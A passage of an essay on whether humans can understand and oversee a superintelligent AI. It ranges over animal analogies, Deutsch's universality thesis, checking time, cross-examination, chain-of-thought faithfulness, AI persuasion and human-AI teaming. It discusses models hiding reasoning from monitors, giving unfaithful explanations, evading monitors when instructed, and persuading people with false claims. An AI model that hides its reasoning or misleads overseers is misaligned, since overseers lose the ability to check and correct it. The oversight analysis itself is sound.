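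Hinton made a similar claim about AI at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. According to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), he said that people might face AI systems that understand things people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. He also said that if a far superior AI says something is true, people had better believe it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, on the same panel, said that the usefulness of these systems would depend on whether their answers were correct and whether people could check them. If Hinton is right, the conclusion about checking holds for at least some of what a superintelligence would tell us.

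### Rats in a prime-number maze

Long before the festival, the linguist Noam Chomsky was using the example of the rat to argue that human minds have limits. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but not one in which they have to turn right at every junction whose number is prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). A rat might memorise the turns in a short maze like this, but it would be lost if more junctions were added. Chomsky expected similar limits in people because he thought that the inborn structure that lets children learn a language so easily must also put other things out of their reach. He called the questions we can answer "problems" and the ones we can't "mysteries". Hinton mentioned Chomsky in the same discussion, but as a researcher who hadn't revised his views enough when language models turned out to work.

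In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn named this idea cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property. McGinn's main example was whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. Introspection reveals only our experiences, and observing a brain reveals only tissue and electrical activity. McGinn argued that no concept we could build from either source would connect experiences to the brain. He still thought the connection was entirely natural and that a differently built mind might grasp it.

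Nobody has solved McGinn's problem, but a long failure is poor evidence of closure, because a species that could never solve a problem would have much the same experience as one that had not yet found the right idea. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's last theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. The same caution applies to Conitzer's example of people's poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

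### Deutsch's answer to Rees

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, takes up Rees's remark about chimpanzees in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and rejects it. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If we can't understand something, we lack either speed and memory or something that no amount of speed and memory would supply.
2. Tools can make up for a lack of speed and memory, as pencil and paper have done for centuries and computers do now.
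3. A limit that no tool could overcome would mean that the world is not explicable. Deutsch regards this as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the Greek myths.
4. The world is explicable, so people can understand anything that has an explanation.
5. Any other being that can create explanations has the same reach, and this includes an AI.

This thesis is Deutsch's explanatory universality. He supports it with other cases in which a small change gave a system unlimited reach. Standard Roman numerals stop at 3,999 unless somebody invents another symbol, whereas ten digits and a rule about their position let us write any whole number. Deutsch thinks that our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to explain things, and that there is no higher level to reach.

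In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch applies the idea to the worry that AI would be to people as people are to insects. He argues that all thinking is computation and that brains can carry out any computation a machine can, so they can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". He adds that technology can equalise both.

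A superior mind might have a special part that ours lack, but Deutsch argues in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch* that engineers could in principle build a substitute and connect it to a human brain. The part would have to work by sending signals to the rest of the brain, and a device could compute the same signals. He even thinks that someone could put a human mind into an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons, although he considers the project highly immoral. On this view, chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory mainly because they lack a program that people already have.

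### Is there only one kind of explainer?

The third step is the weakest, because something can be closed to one kind of mind without being inexplicable. Prime numbers are beyond rats, and no tool that a rat could use would help, yet prime numbers aren't supernatural. McGinn would say the same of humans and the link between brain and mind.

Deutsch can answer that rats don't explain anything, so their failures aren't evidence about creatures that do. But his case then depends on there being only one threshold. If a second one separated humans from some other mind, the world could be fully explicable to that mind but only partly to us. In the book, he calls it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and says he knows of no plausible argument for several levels. The lack of such an argument is a fair reason to treat a single threshold as the simplest assumption, but it isn't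 evidence that a second one doesn't exist.

Deutsch's example of the numerals can also support the other side. Digits that can express every whole number can't express one third until somebody adds fractions, and fractions can't express the square root of two. A system may therefore be universal for one class of things but not for a wider one, and human explanations might be like this too. But a defender of Deutsch could reply that the people who extended the number system had the same sort of brains as the people who had only counted.

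Patel also objected that people differ in ability. More than a fifth of Americans, he said, score at the lowest level of an adult literacy survey and can't total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that they could unless they had brain damage, though they would have to want to and might first have to learn a whole culture. He gave the example of a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel then cited studies in which the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of how adults had treated the twins could explain this.

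None of Patel's evidence shows that anyone is permanently unable to learn quantum computing, because people could learn at very different speeds and still be able to learn the same things. But the thesis is hard to test, because Deutsch can explain almost any failure to learn by the learner's interests or background.

### Is computing the same as understanding?

Kelly's point that computers are equivalent only with unlimited memory and time also applies to brains. Deutsch replies that people can add memory whenever they need it. But a library holds far more than any reader can keep in mind, and somebody has to bring the relevant pieces together. We usually do this by condensing long ideas into short ones. A child who has learned what a prime number is can use the phrase without recalling the definition each time. But nobody has shown that every explanation can be condensed enough for a person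 to keep in mind.

Even with enough memory, a person might carry out a computation without understanding it. Rees illustrates this with the Mandelbrot set, a famously intricate mathematical pattern. The rule for drawing it is short. Pick a number c, start from zero, and keep squaring the result and adding c:

z → z² + c

If c is 1, the results are 1, 2, 5, 26 and so on, growing without limit. If c is −1, they alternate between −1 and 0 forever. c can be any complex number, which corresponds to a point on a plane, and the set contains every c for which the results stay within bounds. Rees writes that anyone who has learned some geometry can picture a circle from its equation, but nobody could picture the Mandelbrot set from its rule, although a computer can draw it easily.

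This example also partly supports Deutsch, because once computers had drawn the pattern, mathematicians were able to explain many of its features. Rees's better example is breaking waves. A computer powerful enough to solve the equations for every atom in a wave might predict the wave perfectly, but scientists wouldn't learn what they want to know from its output. They understand waves through concepts such as turbulence, which don't refer to atoms. Someone has to think of such concepts, and more computing power doesn't guarantee that a human will.

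In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside took him for a Chinese speaker, even though he didn't understand a word. Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man would have to rely on the system's own account of what it had just said, which would not help him if his job were to supervise it.

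Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing in his book, so he could accept much of this. But the 2019 essay moves directly from what brains can compute to what they can think, while reserving the word "thinking" for processes that can create understanding. That move needs a further argument. His proposal to connect new hardware to the brain might supply one, since the enlarged person would be doing the thinking, but overseers can't yet enlarge their brains to keep up with an AI.

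### What people can know about any mind

Against the animal comparisons, the economist Robin Hanson believes that people could understand almost anything important, "given enough of us and enough time". In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) writes that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, this would suggest "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". Computer science, psychology and philosophy have produced many concepts for describing minds. People can use them to imagine a "zoo of possible minds", and to work out when somebody would want to build each kind and which kinds would win out in competition. Hanson admits that our predictions grow hazy, but he thinks we should try to see further anyway.

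Vinding also quotes Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson writes that goldfish can't understand us mainly because "they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension", and that humans don't have that problem. Vinding uses this to support his view that the step from having no concepts to having some can happen only once.

Vinding also quotes the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, who applies the idea to the largest mind he can think of. A Matrioshka brain is a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and uses its energy. Naam says he can "use math to describe to you the limits on such an object", including how much computing it could do before its star died. If several of these brains formed a network, the speed of light would limit how fast they could communicate. The nearest star to the Sun is a little over four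 light years away, so a question sent there and its answer would take more than eight years. Naam also expects competition inside each brain, because its resources would be finite. He thinks game theory and evolutionary theory, which predict parasites, for example, describe such competition.

These replies are convincing arguments against the claim that a superintelligence would be wholly incomprehensible. People who fear superintelligence should welcome them, because if we could know nothing about such a mind, we would have no grounds for predicting that it would gather resources or resist shutdown.

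But some of this knowledge may be compatible with the insect comparison. In an email discussion between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney observed that insects have a working model of humans, even if they don't understand anything. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and fleas and cockroaches have long lived successfully alongside us. He concluded that we might similarly predict some simple things about minds far beyond ours, and suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example. Finney perhaps underrates Hanson's reasoning, because a theory of competition applies to situations nobody has met before, whereas a butterfly's model mostly covers those its ancestors survived. Even so, a butterfly's model doesn't help it tell a person picking flowers from one carrying a net.

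### Knowing a mind and judging its decisions

An overseer is in a similar position when they know what kind of mind they are dealing with but must judge a particular decision. A programmer may know exactly how Stockfish searches for chess moves and still be unable to tell whether its last move was good. A bank can learn from economics that some borrowers will lie about their income, but not which ones.

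The overseer also has to finish in time. Let T be the time that people need to judge a decision, and D the time left before its effects become irreversible. Deutsch's thesis implies at most that T is finite for anything with an explanation. Oversight requires

T ≤ D

Deutsch accepts that some tasks take too long. He told Patel that nobody could solve many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. A 20-city problem has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and a computer that measured a billion a second would need nearly two years to try them all. With 30 cities, it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Better methods solve 30-city problems easily, but larger problems can take too long even with those methods.

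Something can be completely understandable and still take too long for any one overseer to check. Suppose that an AI offers a mathematical proof six million lines long, in which every line follows from earlier ones by a rule that a schoolchild could apply. A person who checked a line a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 50 years to reach the end. No line is beyond human understanding, so the proof is consistent with Deutsch's thesis. But if people had to act on the theorem next week, one person could not check the proof in time.

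Hanson's phrase "enough of us" matters here because 2,500 people could divide the proof between them and check it in one 40-hour week. Together they could establish that the theorem was true, although none of them would know why.

Most decisions don't divide up so neatly, though. If the six million lines were a plan for rebuilding a country's power grid, each reader might correctly find nothing wrong with their own part, and the plan might still be disastrous because two distant parts worked badly together. Somebody would have to understand enough of the whole to notice. Checking the logic also wouldn't tell the readers whether the plan had the right goal.

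An AI could make T longer even if people were capable of understanding all its thoughts. ABC Color reports that, the day after his remark about rats, Hinton warned that AI systems might move to languages that are more efficient but opaque to humans, and said that little time remained to intervene while we still understand them. People might eventually be able to learn such a language, but that would help little if it changed faster than they could learn it.

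On the other hand, people can judge some claims without knowing how the AI arrived at them. If it says two large prime numbers multiply to give a particular 600-digit number, anyone with a laptop can check in a moment, even though no publicly known method could have found those primes within a lifetime on today's computers. They don't need to follow Hinton's advice and simply believe the AI. His advice would matter much more if the AI said a new microbe was safe to release into the sea, and the only quick way to check was to release it.

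## Does shared language let humans check a superintelligence?

People could at least ask the AI why it thought the microbe was safe, which experiments would settle the matter, what would happen if it were wrong, and whether a second AI agreed. A chimpanzee can't ask its keepers questions like these, so the comparison with animals seems to leave out an important difference.

People who expect a powerful AI to take whatever it wants sometimes remark that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, and guesses that a colony could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 of food a day. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. An AI could tell us what it wants and what it offers in return. It might have many concepts that we lack, but Grace doubts that two parties need to share all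 their concepts to trade. For example, humans and ants would both gain if ants could understand "go over there and we won't kill you".

This is a good reply about trade, but checking usually takes more shared concepts than trading does. A customer can buy a loaf without knowing how to bake, but a food inspector has to know what can go wrong in a bakery. Ants may also lack more than language. Grace allows that they may not have the concepts and memory to keep a bargain, and people might similarly lack the concepts or memory to understand some of what a superintelligence tried to tell them.

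### What could an overseer do with answers?

Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can already discuss almost any subject in ordinary words. An overseer can ask such a system what it did and why, which is quicker than reading through a million recorded steps. Overseers can also ask it to teach them the subject, so they need less help the next time.

Cross-examination might work better on an AI than on a human witness. Detectives question suspects separately and compare their stories. Developers could start fifty copies of an AI from the same records, ask each copy a different question, and make sure that no copy saw the others' answers. Suppose that a false story has a chance q of contradicting itself or the records at each question, and that the questions are independent. The chance that it survives n questions is then

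(1 − q)ⁿ

If a liar has a 5% chance of slipping up on each question, its false story survives fifty questions only about 8% of the time. But a much better liar might slip up on one question in a thousand, and its story would survive about 95% of the time. These figures also assume that the questions are independent tests, which they might not be, because copies of one system could all invent the same false story. An honest but mistaken system would also give consistent answers. Some researchers propose having a second AI do the questioning, in a debate before a human judge.

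### Chess lessons for grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn ideas from a superhuman machine comes from the chess experiment that Hewitt and colleagues cited. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and human players didn't. AlphaZero had become far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games.

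Inside the program, every position on the board becomes a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, for which

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step along the line. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that most were zero. Each v was a candidate concept, meaning some feature of the position that AlphaZero's plan increased or preserved.

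The researchers filtered out more than 98% of the candidate concepts before showing any to humans. They first tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't describe those concepts consistently better than human games did.

Each of the four champions first looked for the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

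| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square after Black attacked it with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that, a few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural" and hard to spot, but could follow them once they had seen them.

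Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Some of the later puzzles may have been easier, and the lessons may partly have taught the players to expect strange moves. A comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles would have helped settle this, but few world champions are available to take part. The two filters also make the result look better than randomly chosen concepts would have, although many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or applied to only a single position. Even after the lessons, four of the best players alive missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves.

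The players learned with little help from language. AlphaZero can't speak, and the researchers taught with puzzles to avoid having to find a common language with it. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated, and they warn that their own descriptions of the concepts may miss some of the depth. The study therefore supports Hanson's and Deutsch's optimism about how much people can learn, but gives little support to the claim that this learning depends on conversation. An AI that could answer questions might well teach better, but it could also teach something false, which AlphaZero had no reason to do.

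### Can a system say why it did something?

An overseer who relies on a system's answers needs the system to be able to explain its reasons, to explain them truthfully, and to say things that people can verify. Humans who share a language can fail at any of these. In 2006, lawyers from the US Securities and Exchange Commission questioned the financier Bernard Madoff about his investment business. He expressed himself clearly but lied. He also gave them the number of the account where his trades should have appeared, but they didn't check it, and the fraud continued for another two and a half years.

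A superintelligence that shares our language may still have reasons that our words can't express. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examines a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which are responsible for its strong play. If this network could speak, it could discuss control of the centre fluently and still have no words for what decided its move.

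The system also has to be able to identify how it reached a decision. A language model is trained on many explanations that people gave for their decisions, so it can produce a plausible explanation for almost any decision, including one that it reached in some other way. People also give plausible explanations that don't match how they made their decisions.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read this text without waiting for the system to volunteer information, but the text can mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that developers judge the reasoning by whether the answer is right, and a model can get the right answer by a route that the text doesn't describe. When researchers cut the reasoning short or put mistakes into it, the answer often stays the same, which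 suggests that it didn't depend on those steps.

In another test, the question includes a hint that favours one answer. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), experiments by Turpin and others (2023) and Chen and others (2025) found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. A 2026 study found that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

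Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work from 2025 in which the reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging because a complicated plan to deceive people might be hard to carry out without written reasoning. The reasoning can also reveal more than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that open-weight models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect unfaithful reasoning by comparing the text with the computation inside the model.

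But developers may not be able to count on readable reasoning for long. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers signed a 2025 paper that called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that Astra was harder to monitor than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall. These qualifications are fair, but people need monitoring most when a system tries to hide something, and the tests suggest that monitoring has become less reliable in that situation. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading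 the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) describes a related worry about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These networks pass information through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

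### Language also persuades

A superintelligence that can talk with its overseers may be very good at changing their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations, to measure how persuasive recent AI systems are. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who was trying to win them over. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something uncontroversial.

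All the human participants except the ordinary ones competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved listeners | AI's lead over them |
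|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the remaining experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, listeners who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

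Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues brought 43 debaters back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The coached debaters still lost by about four points, but the AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed.

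Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and true and false claims worked about equally well. Listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had made things up, and false claims left people feeling just as well informed as true ones. This is the study's most worrying result for an overseer who hopes to judge a system by what it says.

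A company could respond by making its AI give short, slow answers. This precaution would be easy to take and would help an overworked overseer like the chief executive in Aguirre's example. But it wouldn't make overseers immune to persuasion, because the slowed-down AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

The listeners were also paid survey participants, not professional overseers, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes or given them a week to check. When the researchers questioned some of them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a later test found no remaining effect on donations. Fading helps when people can reverse a decision, but an overseer who approves something irreversible only has to be persuaded once. Giving 21p more to charity is also a much smaller step than handing over the key,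 which Swoboda and colleagues' argument requires, and we can't tell from the study how much further persuasion could go.

Persuasive AI can also be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A persuasive system that told the truth could leave its overseers better informed than any human adviser could, but they would need some way to tell it from an equally persuasive one that lied.

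Humans can check a superintelligence's answer when it leads them to evidence that the system doesn't control. If an AI recommends closing a bridge because a particular cable has corroded, an engineer can inspect that cable. The explanation saves the engineer from inspecting every cable, but only the inspection shows whether the AI was right. If the AI instead says the bridge will be safe for another forty years, its reasons may be just as clear, but the engineer may have nothing to inspect.

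### Which conclusion does this weaken?

Of the conclusions drawn from species analogies, shared language most weakens the one that humans couldn't instruct a superintelligence. It lets people make general requests and revise them, which the ants in Conitzer's memoirs couldn't do. People can also ask a superintelligence what it would do before it starts. But the system might have options it couldn't describe to them, and a persuasive system could steer people's choice among the options it did describe.

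The conclusion that shared language lets humans check a superintelligence holds only in a weaker form. Chimpanzees get no explanations from their keepers, while people would get claims from a superintelligence that they could compare with one another and sometimes test. When they couldn't test the claims, a false explanation might be worse than none, because people who think they have an answer tend to stop looking. The lawyers who questioned Madoff might have done better if he had refused to talk and they had checked the account instead.

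Shared language hardly changes the conclusion about power, although people could bargain if they had something the system wanted. Grace thinks people might remain useful to AI systems for some time, but she expects that AI will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, which would leave people little to bargain with. Language could even increase the system's power over people, since an AI that could only talk could still ask somebody to act for it.

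## Do tools keep human overseers level with AI?

An overseer who can't test an AI's claims unaided could use another AI to test them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject comparisons with animals partly for this reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word "normal" doesn't imply that AI is minor.

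Their argument about intelligence runs roughly like this:

1. What matters about AI is not how intelligent it is but how much power it brings, where power is "the ability to modify one's environment".
2. Humans owe their power to technology, which changed enormously while their brains stayed much the same.
3. AI is more technology, so people can use it to extend their own abilities.
4. There is therefore no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

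In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, including AI, rather than our biology. When AI improves, people who use it will often improve too.

If AI tools can keep human overseers level with a superintelligence, the species analogy should compare the superintelligence with people equipped with AI systems of their own, not with people who have only their brains. Chimpanzees offer no parallel, because no chimpanzee ever used a human as a tool. The closest any came was to keep signing until a trainer handed over an orange, and none could have sent one trainer to check on another.

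According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research thinks that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that includes people, and that separating AI from people makes it dangerous. But an individual in such a system may have almost no say over it.

### Who is driving the train?

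The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He borrows from a half-joking 2017 paper that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. On this reasoning, size has many dimensions, and a person standing on top of a train may in some sense be larger than the train. Alexander advises ignoring such arguments and saying with confidence that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Likewise, he argues, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and we couldn't predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

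This is a good answer to anyone who says that intelligence can't be compared. It is a weaker answer to the claim about power, because a person on top of a train does gain its speed. But the driver controls where the train goes, and a prisoner tied to the roof travels as fast as the driver. Similarly, people have the power of their AI systems only if they direct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore can't use the combined power of people and AI to show that people would stay in control, because the combination has that power only if people stay in control.

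*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, responds that many readers like the essay because they want it to be true. Its main objection to the claim about people with AI is that the claim is "approximately true by construction", since any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person using it. A toddler who plays whatever move a chess program shows is at least as strong as the program, but is no better at noticing a bad move than before.

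The post also observes that AI systems can use tools, including other AI systems. If both sides have the same tools, those tools no longer give people an advantage.

The post concedes that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but says they make up for it because "they hire all the physicists". This seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more than it hurts it, since presidents who couldn't do the physics have directed physicists for generations. But a president who doubts one physicist can ask another of about the same ability, who has no particular reason to cover for the first. An overseer of a superintelligence might have nobody as capable to ask except another superintelligence.

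Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and they think trained people are already close to that limit. Alexander objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they never meant unaided brains. In their view, a visitor from the savannah couldn't predict an election at all, but a trained team with polls and some fairly simple computation can extract nearly all the useful information from the data.

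The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but may not hold much longer. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had passed the median member of the public but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute's latest straight-line projection has the models matching the best forecasters by mid-2027. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes another contest, in which AI beat people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. The contest covered business rather than geopolitics, but chance plays a large part in both. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on persuasion don't settle the other half of the prediction, because their listeners gave to charity, which people often do willingly.

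The reply to Alexander has a problem that is clear even before the forecasting results are in. The prediction can fail if the human team may use only simple tools, but it can hardly fail if the team may use the best AI available, for the same reason that the toddler can't lose to the chess program.

### Can people trust the tool?

People could use one AI to check another. If the checker is as capable as the system it checks, people can't follow its work either, so they have to trust it. If it is weaker, it may miss things, and some of the capability gap remains.

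A weaker checker may still be well worth having. In the game of finding hidden flaws, an inspector 900 Elo points behind an AI catches about one flaw in 180, while a tool only 200 points behind catches about one in four. (Some researchers propose a chain of AI overseers, each a little weaker than the system it watches.)

A checker can also be far less intelligent than the system it checks and still be better at the one task that matters. For the six-million-line proof, a computer program that tests whether each line follows from earlier ones can be short enough for experts to read in full, and it works no matter how the proof was found. People can trust it for much the same reasons that they trust a calculator. This avoids the dilemma, but only where people can state exactly what counts as correct, which they can do for a proof but not for a plan to rebuild a power grid or the claim that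 a microbe is safe.

For harder questions, people need a tool that makes judgements, and they then have to find out how good those judgements are. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software that the American company Epic sells to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it looked accurate in the tests because it was repeating conclusions that doctors had already correctly reached.

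If people have trouble testing simple software like this, which nobody designed to deceive them, they should expect more trouble testing a superintelligent tool that might be trying to. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) similarly objects to comparing AI with electricity because AI is "far more unknowable".

The sepsis tool would have been more useful if it had noticed things that doctors didn't. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports research by an economist named Moehring, who found that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes make a better partner if its training uses information that the human doesn't already have. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that a person misses 30% of flaws, and that a strong tool misses only 20%, all of which the person would also have missed. Together they miss 20%. A weaker tool that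 misses 30%, but whose misses have nothing to do with the person's, brings the total down to

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

People who lack a checker as good as the system they oversee can combine several weaker ones that fail in different ways. This works much better against accidental flaws than against deliberate ones, because a system that was trying to hide something and knew its checkers well would choose the kind of flaw that all of them miss.

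In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a more cautious version of the tool view. He recommends building capable systems out of several components, AI and ordinary software, that work together in ways people can monitor. Some components might be opaque, but none would be close to general intelligence by itself, so people would never face one mind that they had to trust. The proposal depends on nobody building superintelligence anyway and on somebody understanding how the parts affect one another. For people who have already decided not to build superintelligence, it is a sensible way to get much of the benefit.

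### What happened to human players in chess?

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that play better than they do. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov began promoting a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. Teams of a human and a computer became known as centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with programs running on three ordinary machines. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with computers could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that across the freestyle events from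 2005 to 2008, teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone.

The amateurs seem to have won because they were good at getting the most out of their programs and at choosing a move when the programs recommended different ones. They can't have been better at chess than the grandmasters or the programs. This is encouraging for oversight because it means people can add something to machines that are much better than they are. Popular books soon presented such teams of people and machines as the future of work. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* names two of these books, Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over* and *The Second Machine Age* by Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson.

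*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the human partner became useless in chess around 2013. The post cites no tournament for that date, and the change was probably gradual, but hardly anybody disputes the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that the human partner in chess "can hardly do better than simply deferring to AI". Players in international correspondence chess are still allowed to consult programs, but nearly every game at the top level ends in a draw, so a player who did add something to the program's play would rarely win as a result.

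The two sides disagree about how typical chess is. Narayanan and Kapoor think that machines win at chess because of speed, and that speed matters that much in few real tasks. The post replies with two examples: the prediction of protein structures, where people had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the program AlphaFold reached about 90%, and recent proofs of theorems on which mathematicians had spent years. The protein example is ambiguous, because the scientists who stalled were already using computers, and those who now use AlphaFold are people with a better tool. But nobody thinks that a biologist would improve AlphaFold's predictions by adjusting them by hand, so people no longer have a part in that step, even though they gained enormously from the tool.

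### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). This shortfall appeared in tasks that involved making decisions, and combinations did relatively better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination beat people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

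The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most used systems much weaker than today's. We can't tell from the results how well people work with current systems, but they do count against the assumption that a person and a machine together must outperform the machine alone.

To see how a careful person could make things worse, suppose that an AI is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share f of its mistakes but also spoils a share d of its right answers. The two together are then right in a share

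a(1 − d) + (1 − a)f

of cases. This is an improvement only if

f / d > a / (1 − a)

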